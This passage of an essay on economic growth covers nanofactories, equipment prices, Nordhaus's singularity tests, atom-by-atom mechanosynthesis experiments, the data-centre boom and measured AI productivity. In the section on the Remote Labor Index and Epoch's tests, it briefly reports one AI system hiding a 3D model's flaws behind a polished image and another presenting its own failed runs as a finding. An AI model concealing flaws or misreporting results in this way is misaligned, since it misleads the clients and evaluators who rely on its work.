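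Nordhaus estimated the elasticity between consumer goods by comparing changes in price with changes in spending across 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. If demand were elastic, people would spend more on the categories that became relatively cheap. Over the whole period they spent slightly less on them, which implies an elasticity below 1. De Long's preferred figure for manufactured goods, one half, is also below 1. The shift towards sectors with slow productivity growth has reduced growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

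Information technology is a partial exception. Nordhaus grouped six categories, including telephones, internet services and information equipment. Their combined price fell steadily while their share of spending rose in every period he examined. Elastic demand could explain the rising share, but a comparison across the six categories did not show such demand consistently, and rising incomes or entirely new products could also be the cause. If nanofactories mostly made new kinds of goods, demand for them might behave more like demand for electronics than for furniture, and the gain could be much larger than 23 percent.

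These estimates weaken the case for nanofactories more than the case for machine intelligence, because they describe how employers have used equipment that could not do most of their workers' jobs. Employers would probably face the same limits in replacing workers with cheaper equipment of that kind, although nobody has observed a 100-fold price fall across all capital goods. Machine intelligence would raise the elasticity because it could do more of those jobs.

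Economists are looking for signs of such a change in the shares of income that go to AI and to workers. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, use this relationship:

AI capital's share ÷ labour's share ∝ (wage ÷ rental price of AI capital)^(σ − 1)

If AI gets ten times cheaper relative to wages and the elasticity σ is 1.5, the ratio of AI's share to labor's rises about threefold. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls to about a third. So if AI's share rises as its price falls, σ is probably above 1.

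The test is unreliable for now. A few companies do most of the investing, so the numbers may not reflect the rest of the economy. Businesses often rent AI as a cloud service, which national accounts may record as a running cost instead of capital. Employers also need time to reorganise before they can use AI well, so the observed response understates the eventual one. Bontadini and colleagues conclude that their estimates fit an economy that has not yet reorganised enough and in which weak links still limit output.

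### Cheaper equipment and postwar growth

The postwar United States went through a slow version of the second example. *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) separated improvements in equipment from improvements that make all inputs more productive, and found that better equipment accounted for most of the growth.

Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, give the calculation. Equipment earns 17 percent of income and structures earn 13 percent, and the price of equipment fell by 4 percent a year relative to consumer goods, after allowing for quality. Their formula for long-run growth in output per hour of work is:

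growth = (z + 0.17 × q) ÷ (1 − 0.17 − 0.13)

The variable z is general technical progress, estimated at 0.38 percent a year, and q is the improvement in equipment, 4 percent a year. Cheaper equipment adds almost 1 percentage point a year, or 63 percent of growth, and general progress adds 35 percent.

This is a much better precedent for nanotechnology than Hanson's figure of 3.5 percent suggests. Equipment throughout the economy earns five times what he attributed to all physical capital in manufacturing, and dividing by 0.70 accounts for the extra saving that follows. If nanofactories made equipment 100 times cheaper, output would roughly triple under the formula. That price fall would take 115 years at the postwar pace of 4 percent a year. If it took 20 years, it would raise annual growth by as much as 5.6 percentage points over those years.

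However, the formula assumes an elasticity of 1 between equipment and labour, which Gechert and colleagues reject. It also counts all the gains from machines taking over people's work as gains from better equipment. When a cheap computer replaces a roomful of clerks, for example, Jones and Tonetti would count much of the gain as automation. Nanofactories that only made existing kinds of equipment cheaper would not repeat that part of the gain.

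Businesses also take a long time to learn how to use new equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a study in which 265 innovations took an average of 41 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual users. They also cite an estimate that putting new technologies to use costs about 20 times as much as the research behind them. In one of their simulations, equipment starts improving by 5 percent a year instead of 3.5. Productivity drops below its old path and takes about thirty years to catch up, because each new machine is harder to learn. A sudden fall in the price of equipment could also hold productivity down at first, at least while people had to do the learning.

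### The long fall in computer prices

Computing shows what happens when one product gets cheaper about as fast as nanofactory advocates expect. According to Nordhaus, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. Even if this means only that a dollar bought 53 percent more computing each year, it bought more than ten trillion times as much in 2014 as in 1940. On that reading, computing became 100 times cheaper about every 11 years, nearly twice as fast as durable goods do in Freitas's scenario.

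Economic growth did not explode, but information technology had a large effect for such a small sector. Cato Institute's *Understanding Growth Slowdown* describes a study of 65 American industries by the economists Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Jon Samuels. The industries producing information technology made up only 2.5 percent of output over the postwar period, yet they accounted for a disproportionate share of productivity growth after the early 1970s.

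The clearest acceleration did not come until after 1995. *What Drives Productivity Growth?* (2001), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that output per hour grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and 2.5 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. Economists disagreed at the time about how much of the increase came from computers. The Cato Institute's account attributes the faster growth to the internet and says it ended in the mid-2000s.

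By Hulten's rule, a sector that makes up 2.5 percent of output and becomes 53 percent more productive every year would add about 1 percentage point to annual growth. That estimate is generous, because much of information technology improved more slowly than raw computing. Manufacturing is about four times as large, so equally fast progress in all of it might add 4 points a year for as long as its share of output did not shrink.

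Computers also show that a product can need fewer resources as it becomes cheaper. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a given amount of computation fell by a factor of roughly ten trillion between ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and a recent desktop machine. But information can be processed with tiny amounts of matter, whereas houses and meals can't shrink in the same way.

### Nordhaus's tests

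Nordhaus also asks what would happen if information capital, such as computers and software, became a good enough substitute for labour. In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth starts at an ordinary pace and accelerates beyond any limit after about 70 years, even though the rate of invention stays constant. Information capital becomes almost the only input, and it produces more of itself. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but wages still grow faster and faster.

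An economy on this path should show early signs in several statistics. Nordhaus tested six of them on American data up to about 2015, and defined an economic singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) has since updated three of the six tests.

| Sign of approaching explosive growth | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
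| An elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Left out, because estimates are hard to keep consistent |
| Rising productivity growth | No | Neutral |
| A rising share of income for capital | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | Left out, because the ratio could move either way |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
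| Fast productivity growth that statisticians miss | No | Left out, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital earns about 80 percent of income. Capital's share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would bring it to 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital's share would take more than a century to get that high. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

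Hanson agreed that this model fits the data badly. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he added that the best estimates put the elasticity between capital and labour below 1. But he called the model "far from the only possible economic model" of a singularity and asked readers for one that fits better.

Most of these tests would not detect the approach of faster growth in his own model of machine workers. Investors in that model build no machine workers until the machines cost less than people, so the statistics could look ordinary until shortly before growth took off. The ratio of capital to output might even fall, when the test requires it to rise, because each unit of capital would produce more once machines could staff factories day and night. The Stanford researchers dropped that test for much the same reason.

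A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we approaching the singularity* accepted some of the tests as evidence against an early singularity but doubted the model's assumption that physical capital keeps growing slowly. Nanofactories or robot factories would make that assumption false.

The Stanford tracker now follows 12 indicators and finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Two count as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. Even the "strong" evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers compare recent values with each indicator's 2010 level, not with a continuation of its trend. Capital's share is rated strong for continuing a rise that began long before today's AI.

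Output growth and productivity growth are among the neutral indicators. Even a clear rise in output per hour would not settle the matter, as CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains. Compared with 2013–2019, growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year through 2025, while output growth barely changed. New technology could cause this, but so could employers cutting surplus hours after a disruption.

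Capital's share of income can help distinguish the two technologies. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, cheap equipment alone would reduce that share, while machines that replaced workers would raise it. The long rise in capital's share therefore looks more like a result of automation than of cheaper equipment, although economists do not agree on its causes.

One of the tracker's new indicators measures how close an industry is to running without people. It is the share of each dollar spent on the industry's products that ends up as income for capital instead of labour, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100 percent, machines would make machines with no human work at any stage, as in the 40 percent growth example and Hall's picture of nanofactories. For electronics, the share has been flat or falling slightly.

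## How far nanotechnology has come

Every estimate of nanofactories' effect on growth assumes that somebody will build one. Companies already sell many products with nanoscale parts, but molecular manufacturing still consists of laboratory experiments in which researchers add or remove a few atoms at a time. The well-known forecasts of a trillion-dollar nanotechnology industry were about nanoscale products, not nanofactories.

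### Forecasts of a trillion-dollar market

In 2001 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) forecast that annual worldwide sales of products depending on nanotechnology would reach about $1 trillion by around 2015. The largest items were $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for semiconductors and $180 billion for medicines. In 2004 the consultancy Lux Research forecast $2.6 trillion for 2014. Whether these forecasts came true depends almost entirely on which sales one counts.

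| Figure | What it covers | Revenue in a year |
|---|---|---|
| NSF forecast for about 2015 | Products that depend on nanotechnology, worldwide | $1 trillion |
| Lux forecast for 2014 | Goods that contain nanotechnology, worldwide | $2.6 trillion |
| Lux's later estimate for 2014 | Goods that contain nanotechnology, worldwide | About $1.6 trillion |
| Official US count for 2017 | US companies mainly engaged in nanotechnology research and development | $42 billion |

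The trillion-dollar totals include the full price of the finished product. If a $30,000 car has a coating with $50 of nanoparticles in it, the whole $30,000 counts. Computer chips inflate the total too. World chip sales were about $335 billion in 2015, and every advanced chip has parts smaller than 100 nanometres. So the NSF's forecast of $300 billion for semiconductors was almost certain to come true as long as chipmakers kept shrinking transistors, as they had for decades.

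The official count has the opposite fault, because it leaves out chipmakers, drug companies and anyone else whose main business is not nanotechnology research. The $42 billion equalled about 0.2 percent of US GDP. None of these totals measures what matters for growth, which is how much better or cheaper nanoscale parts make the products that contain them.

### An inverted microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a fine metal tip over a surface at a distance of about a nanometre. A small voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and the current falls steeply with distance, so measuring the current shows the height of each atom. The tip can also move atoms. In 1989 IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel.

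Those xenon atoms only rested on the metal. The covalent bonds that hold most solid materials together are much harder to make and break in a controlled way. One reason is that nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of a metal tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment.

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, gets around this by swapping the roles of tip and surface. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers build on the moving probe, which ends in a flat terrace of silicon crystal tens of nanometres across. Tall molecules scattered over the silicon below act as the tips, and each gives an image of the terrace above it.

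The molecules are also the tools. Each has a rigid cage, three legs that can bond to the silicon, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. The researchers place the two carbon atoms on a hydrogen-covered probe in five steps.

1. They find a molecule that stands upright, which they can tell from the image it gives, and use it to inspect the building site.
2. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the site with voltage pulses, which leaves two reactive spots.
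3. They raise the voltage to knock off the iodine cap, well away from the site.
4. They line up the molecule with the spots, set the voltage to zero, push the two together and pull them apart. They take an image and try again 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) deeper, until something changes.
5. They inspect the result with a fresh molecule.

Since the voltage is zero in the fourth step, only the motion drives the reaction. Barrera and colleagues calculated this for the simplest operation, in which the tool pulls one hydrogen atom off the silicon. The atom's energy would be about 2 electronvolts lower on the tool, but while the tool is at a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the atom on the silicon. The barrier shrinks as the tool gets closer and finally vanishes, so the atom moves across even at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero.

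Preparing the probe used to depend on luck and took from a few hours to a month. The company now prepares it by heating an etched silicon pyramid to 1,200 °C for five minutes, and can clean the same probe this way at least a dozen times.

### What the experiments achieved

Two more papers extend this work from hydrogen to other elements. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed two-carbon units on silicon covered with hydrogen. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, added carbon to bare silicon and also removed silicon from it. Robert Freitas, who worked out the economics of household nanofactories, is an author of all three papers.

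| Operation | Paper | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 28 | 27, of which 20 hit the intended atom |
| Remove a second one to complete a pair | Barrera and colleagues | 24 | 24, of which 21 hit the intended atom |
| Place a two-carbon unit on a prepared site | Cowie and colleagues | 197 | 184 (93%) |
| Place another unit beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 73 | 71 (97%) |
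| Lengthen one unit to four carbons | Cowie and colleagues | 49 | 45 (92%) |
| Lengthen the other unit to four carbons | Cowie and colleagues | 32 | 27 (84%) |
| Place a two-carbon unit on bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 197 | 107 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool, at 4 kelvin | Blue and colleagues | 63 | 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool, at 77 kelvin | Blue and colleagues | 100 | 100 |

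The same tool placed carbon far more reliably on the hydrogen-covered surface than on the bare one. Hydrogen makes most of the surface unreactive, so the carbon can bond only where the researchers have removed the hydrogen. Hydrogen also holds the silicon atoms in place, whereas on bare silicon the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon behind. The 93 percent figure does not include preparing the reactive spots or finding an upright molecule.

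To make a chain, the researchers pressed a second tool against a pair of carbon atoms they had already placed. The new pair bonded to the old one, and the four atoms settled across the gap between two rows of silicon. Building two such chains side by side takes four operations. Multiplying their success rates gives about a 70 percent chance that all four will succeed.

The largest carbon pattern was an X made of nine separate two-carbon units, or 18 atoms. Such units stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

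Blue and colleagues achieved the perfect record for removing silicon, with no failures in 163 attempts, by changing the tool. They swapped the germanium atom that held the head for a carbon atom, which grips the head more tightly, and shortened the legs. With these changes, the tool kept its carbon pair and pulled the silicon atom out with it. They used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in the shape of an L. The record is impressive, although the true failure rate could still be nearly 2 percent.

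These structures contain no more atoms than IBM's xenon letters. The advance is that the bonds are covalent, and researchers can now choose where one forms, check that it has formed, and attach something else to the result.

The company is also trying other building blocks. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of the company's researchers, describes tools meant to deliver a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. The programme of the CAP Congress (2026), a meeting of Canadian physicists, lists a talk on placing two carbons with one hydrogen. That unit has two different ends, so a builder would have to control its orientation as well as its position.

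Other groups have worked on similar methods. The US Department of Energy describes a project to sculpt microscope tips by pulling off stray atoms one at a time, with the long-term aim of building small products on surfaces.

### How far this is from a gram

The three papers report success rates but not how long an operation takes. One placement a minute is probably a generous guess, since each requires several images and often several approaches. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so assembling it would take about 2.5 × 10²² reactions if each added two atoms. The table compares the assumed speed with the 100 million reactions a second that Drexler expects from a single device in a nanofactory.

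| Speed of one device | Time for one device to make a gram | Devices needed to make a gram in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One placement a minute | 48 quadrillion years | 420 billion billion |
| 100 million placements a second | 8 million years | 70 billion |

The first time in the table is more than three million times the age of the universe. If the researchers could work sixty times faster than assumed, one microscope would still take about 800 trillion years. A million microscopes, each a million times as fast as the table's, would take 48,000 years.

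Engineers have ideas for going faster. Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*, discuss a related technique that draws patterns by removing hydrogen from silicon, and suggest steadier tips, faster motors and many tips working side by side on one chip. Software could also take over from the human operator. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. These improvements might be enough for making quantum devices, where a few well-placed atoms can be valuable, but they would not be enough for making goods by the kilogram.

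The supply of tools is another limit. Each tool molecule delivers one pair of carbon atoms and is then used up, and the pair makes up only about 5 percent of the molecule's weight. A gram of product would therefore take roughly 20 grams of tools, which chemists would first have to make by ordinary methods. A nanofactory would have to reload its tools, which researchers have not yet done in these experiments.

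Going from one placement a minute to a gram an hour takes about 69 doublings. If output doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, that would take about 137 years, which falls within Hanson's guess of one to three centuries for full nanotechnology. Self-copying would shorten that time, but current speeds help little in predicting when self-copying will start.

### Structures that assemble themselves

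Chemists avoid the problem of speed by letting molecules assemble themselves. In DNA origami, they mix one long strand of DNA with a few hundred short ones. Each short strand sticks to chosen parts of the long one, and together they fold it into a designed shape as the mixture cools. Billions of copies can form at once in a test tube. Drexler had such methods in mind when he told Hanson to judge progress by the molecular sciences.

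Researchers are getting better at designing these structures. In 2025 Oleg Gang's team at Columbia University published a method for working out which DNA blocks will assemble into a desired three-dimensional arrangement. The same year David Baker's group at the University of Washington published enzymes it had designed with AI software. Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular reactions, and these carry out a reaction with several chemical steps, a kind that earlier designs had struggled with.

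DNA and proteins are soft, however, and most work only in water and within a narrow range of temperatures, so nobody can make something like a turbine blade out of them. An enzyme brings molecules together and makes them react, much as Drexler's devices would, but it doesn't put the product at a chosen place in a solid object. Drexler sees DNA and proteins as a way to build the first generation of better tools. This seems a more promising way to produce large quantities than using a microscope, but nobody has yet made the step from soft structures to hard ones.

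### The objections of Smalley and Jones

The best-known critic of molecular manufacturing was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In the early 2000s, he made two objections. He argued that a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that there is no room for that many "fat fingers". He added that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom that bonded to the tool would not come off in the right place. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that a tool would hold one reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond.

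The new experiments support Drexler on both points. One molecule with no fingers steers the reaction, and the carbon leaves it over 90 percent of the time on a prepared site. This success rate was not guaranteed, because when the researchers pull the tool back, either the carbon's bond to the tool or its bond to the silicon has to break. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond to the tool is very slightly stronger.

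Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in cryonics (preserving the dead at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them), concludes that Smalley's objections about fat and sticky fingers have turned out to describe design problems rather than fundamental barriers. The article favors Drexler, but its conclusion is fair for the reactions tested so far, which involve only a few elements on one kind of surface. Smalley also doubted that such precise chemistry could work without water, which enzymes need, but these reactions took place in a vacuum.

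Smalley also objected that a single assembler would need millions of years to produce a few tens of grams. Drexler's answer, like Phoenix's, is to use vast numbers of assemblers, but the experiments provide no evidence that anyone can make them.

Richard Jones, a British physicist, accepts that molecular machines are possible, since every living cell contains them. In *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture*, published in the same 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum as Hanson's essay, he doubts they can be built like tiny versions of ordinary machinery. At that scale, heat makes every part shake, surfaces stick to each other, and a small part's surface atoms may rearrange themselves. A nanofactory would also have to keep its interior perfectly clean while taking in raw materials from a dirty environment. Jones expects more from soft, wet machines that make use of the shaking, as cells do.

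The experiments bear on some of these problems.

- **Rearranging surfaces.** Blue and colleagues saw this happen. When they removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind paired up in a new way. Hydrogen prevented most of this in the other experiments, but nobody has tested it on a free-standing machine part.
- **Heat.** The redesigned tool worked as well at 77 kelvin as at 4. Room temperature is almost 300 kelvin, and the carbon placements were all at about 4.
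- **Friction and sticking.** The researchers have not built anything with moving parts.
- **Raw materials.** They deposited the tool molecules in advance, at random, and then searched for good ones. A nanofactory would need a steady supply in the right positions.

Errors are a serious problem for any of these designs. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, a product that takes ten steps comes out right about half the time, and one that takes a thousand steps practically never does. The error rate per step would have to be about 100,000 times lower to give a product that takes a million steps an even chance of coming out perfect.

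The alternative is to find and repair mistakes. Blue and colleagues did this once, using another tool to remove a stray silicon atom that an operation had left on the surface. Because the same molecules make images and carry out reactions, the method is well suited to checking. But taking an image after every step is a large part of why the method is slow. A factory would need either far more reliable reactions or a much quicker test.

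Self-copying is further away still. The experiments have added only carbon to silicon, while the original tool also contains germanium, oxygen, hydrogen and iodine. So the tools can't yet build another tool, let alone the microscope that moves them.

All of this work comes from one company. It has filed patents, wants to sell the technology, and keeps most of its data private. Biostasis lists independent replication, reloading the tools, and running many of them in parallel among the open questions.

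### What this means for growth

The experiments make molecular manufacturing somewhat more likely to be possible. If Smalley's chemical objections had been right, mechanically guided reactions like these could not have worked reliably, and Drexler's nanofactories could never have affected growth. People who dismissed nanofactories because of those objections now have reason to reconsider.

The evidence on timing is weaker. In 2013 Hanson asked for better estimates of how close the world was to full nanotechnology. These results don't provide one, because placing a few atoms well is very different from building a machine that copies itself. But they do make it very unlikely that nanofactories will affect growth in the next few years unless research speeds up enormously, which AI might cause.

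The experiments are almost no help in estimating how much nanofactories would add to growth. Placing carbon more reliably does not change how readily people switch to cheaper goods or how many workers are available to use cheaper equipment. An economist who in 2024 expected nanofactories to bring a one-time gain of 20 percent, or a tenfold gain, has no reason to expect more now.

Two measurements would be much more useful for that question. One is the cost of a kilogram of product, including failed attempts and spent tools. The other is the time a system takes to make all of its own parts. Researchers can't measure either until they have a machine that makes products in bulk or copies itself.

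## What AI has done so far to output and research

Nobody has built a nanofactory, so economists can only estimate how one would affect growth. AI is already in use, and its effects are beginning to show in statistics and experiments. Some of these effects come from spending on AI and others from the work it does. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if the computers are never used. AI raises productivity only if the same people and equipment produce more with it. The argument that machine intelligence would transform growth depends on such productivity gains.

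### Output from building data centres

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates how much the data-centre boom has added to the US economy. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model, to compare the economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, actual spending exceeded that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP.

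| Case | Effect on US GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra data centre spending, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| The same, plus the stock market boom | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Spending stays at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Spending grows by another 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

The first figure is small because about three quarters of the extra spending goes to imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imported equipment worth about 1 percent of GDP, which leaves about 0.3 percent. In the model, the Federal Reserve also raises interest rates, which discourages other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres did fall, from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, though the boom may not be the only reason.

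Imports don't reduce the effect on world output, because a chip made in Taiwan counts towards Taiwan's output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the extra spending would add about a third of 1 percent to world output if it displaced nothing else.

These effects raise the level of output, not its long-run growth rate. If spending stays at 1.6 percent of GDP, the gain grows a little further and then stops. If the boom ended and AI stocks lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, according to Furman's model.

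A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported a much larger figure from Furman, who calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth. The calculation shows which categories of spending rose, but it doesn't subtract the imports that went into them or account for what people would otherwise have done with the money. Furman guessed at the time that, without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up for about half of its contribution.

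Official figures may miss some of the investment. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* looks at capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle up to mid-2025. If the official data fully included this spending, US GDP would be about 0.6 percent higher than without the boom. That is still a small effect, though roughly double Furman's later figure for spending alone.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects $10.3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of US GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the American booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications. If three quarters of it still went on imports, the domestic part would be about 0.9 percent of GDP. Even if Americans made every chip, spending a steady 3.6 percent of GDP would not keep raising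 the growth rate, and the data centres could do that only through what people use them for.

### Productivity

Furman leaves productivity out of his estimate. He thinks he can see signs of a gain "if you squint", but calls them debatable and not large. Federal Reserve staff reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They did most of their analysis in June 2026. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate the spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). More firms are adopting AI, but most still use it lightly or not at all.

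The same review finds small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of effects on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. The effect on prices is clearer. Demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips, software has also become more expensive, and together these increases have raised overall inflation.

Experiments on individual workers measure productivity more directly. In early 2025 METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, had 16 experienced software developers work on their own projects and let them use AI on a random half of the tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) has since reported that newer models probably speed developers up.

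The gain is now hard to measure this way because developers must be willing to do half of their tasks without AI. Some now expect AI to help so much that they decline to take part or withhold the tasks on which it would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also reduced participation. Because these developers and tasks are missing, the true gain is probably larger than the measured one.

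Even a large increase in programmers' productivity would raise GDP very little, because programmers earn only a few percent of all pay. AI has to be useful in many more kinds of work to have a big effect on output.

### How much paid work AI can do

GDP and employment figures reflect what employers have already done with AI, which may lag well behind what it can do. The Remote Labor Index is an attempt to measure that capability with real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains the scoring. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The index is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

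The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| AI system | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
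| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of this rise comes from giving the models better conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise the work. But an employer could do the same, so the higher scores are the relevant ones.

Human judging matters a good deal because the Center's automated judge was more lenient, passing 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects when people had passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model of a bathroom and hid its flaws with an attractive picture from an image generator, so a judge that didn't open the 3D file would miss them.

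An agent that scores 41.3 percent would save clients less than 41.3 percent of the work, because they don't know in advance which projects it will get right and so have to check them all. Suppose checking a project takes a tenth as long as doing it, failed work is useless, and the AI costs almost nothing. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the AI first would add 7.5 percent to the work. At 15.8 percent it would save about 6 percent, and at 41.3 percent about 31 percent. On these made-up but plausible assumptions, AI went from adding work to saving a lot of it in about a year. That is a reason not to read too much into productivity figures that mostly predate the summer of 2026.

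The saving would still be a one-time gain, not a lasting increase in the growth rate. If projects like these made up a tenth of all paid work, a 31 percent saving would free about 3 percent of the workforce's time. And most jobs don't consist of separate commissions that each come with a written brief and all the necessary files.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, has tried to automate its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI systems on tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, using the same requirements that Epoch's employees have to meet. A score of 100 percent meant that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

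That doesn't put them 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee would have to find and fix such mistakes before anyone could use the work.

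A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's capabilities index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

The result of zero partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had earlier dropped a task that involved making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once AI masters them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that still need people.

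On both tests, AI's ability varies a great deal from task to task. In programming, AI usually does worse on tasks that take people longer, so researchers often measure progress by the length of task a model can complete. The Remote Labor Index doesn't show this pattern. AI finishes some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it can't yet do some things that skilled people do quickly, such as transcribing music. The length of programming task AI can complete is therefore a poor guide to when it will be able to do most jobs.

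### Robots and physical work

The index covers only work that people can do on a computer. Hanson's argument is about labour in general, so machines would also have to cook, nurse, mend roofs and build power stations. There is much less evidence that they can do this work. Anthropic reports that its newest models made substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but a model can pass such a test and still be far from able to do a job on a building site.

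The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, or about one for every 800 workers in the world. Most of them repeat a few fixed movements, such as welding or lifting parts. The number in use had grown by 9 percent in a year. At that rate it would double in about eight years, compared with about one year at the start of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

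Furman reports that US spending on factory construction fell by 22 percent over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs. If companies expected robots to start building robots soon, they would presumably be putting up more factories. But the fall is only weak evidence against an industrial explosion, because subsidies for chip plants had made the earlier level unusually high and most of the equipment for data centres comes from factories abroad. It does suggest that the boom has so far been in computing, with people still doing the building.

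### The speed of AI research

AI could have a small effect on output now and a large one later if it speeds up the research that improves AI. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

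Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this estimate. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so it is more certain that progress on the index has sped up than by how much.

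METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power that goes into making a model) does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster.

A doubling in overall speed implies a much larger gain for the researchers themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates that gain in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

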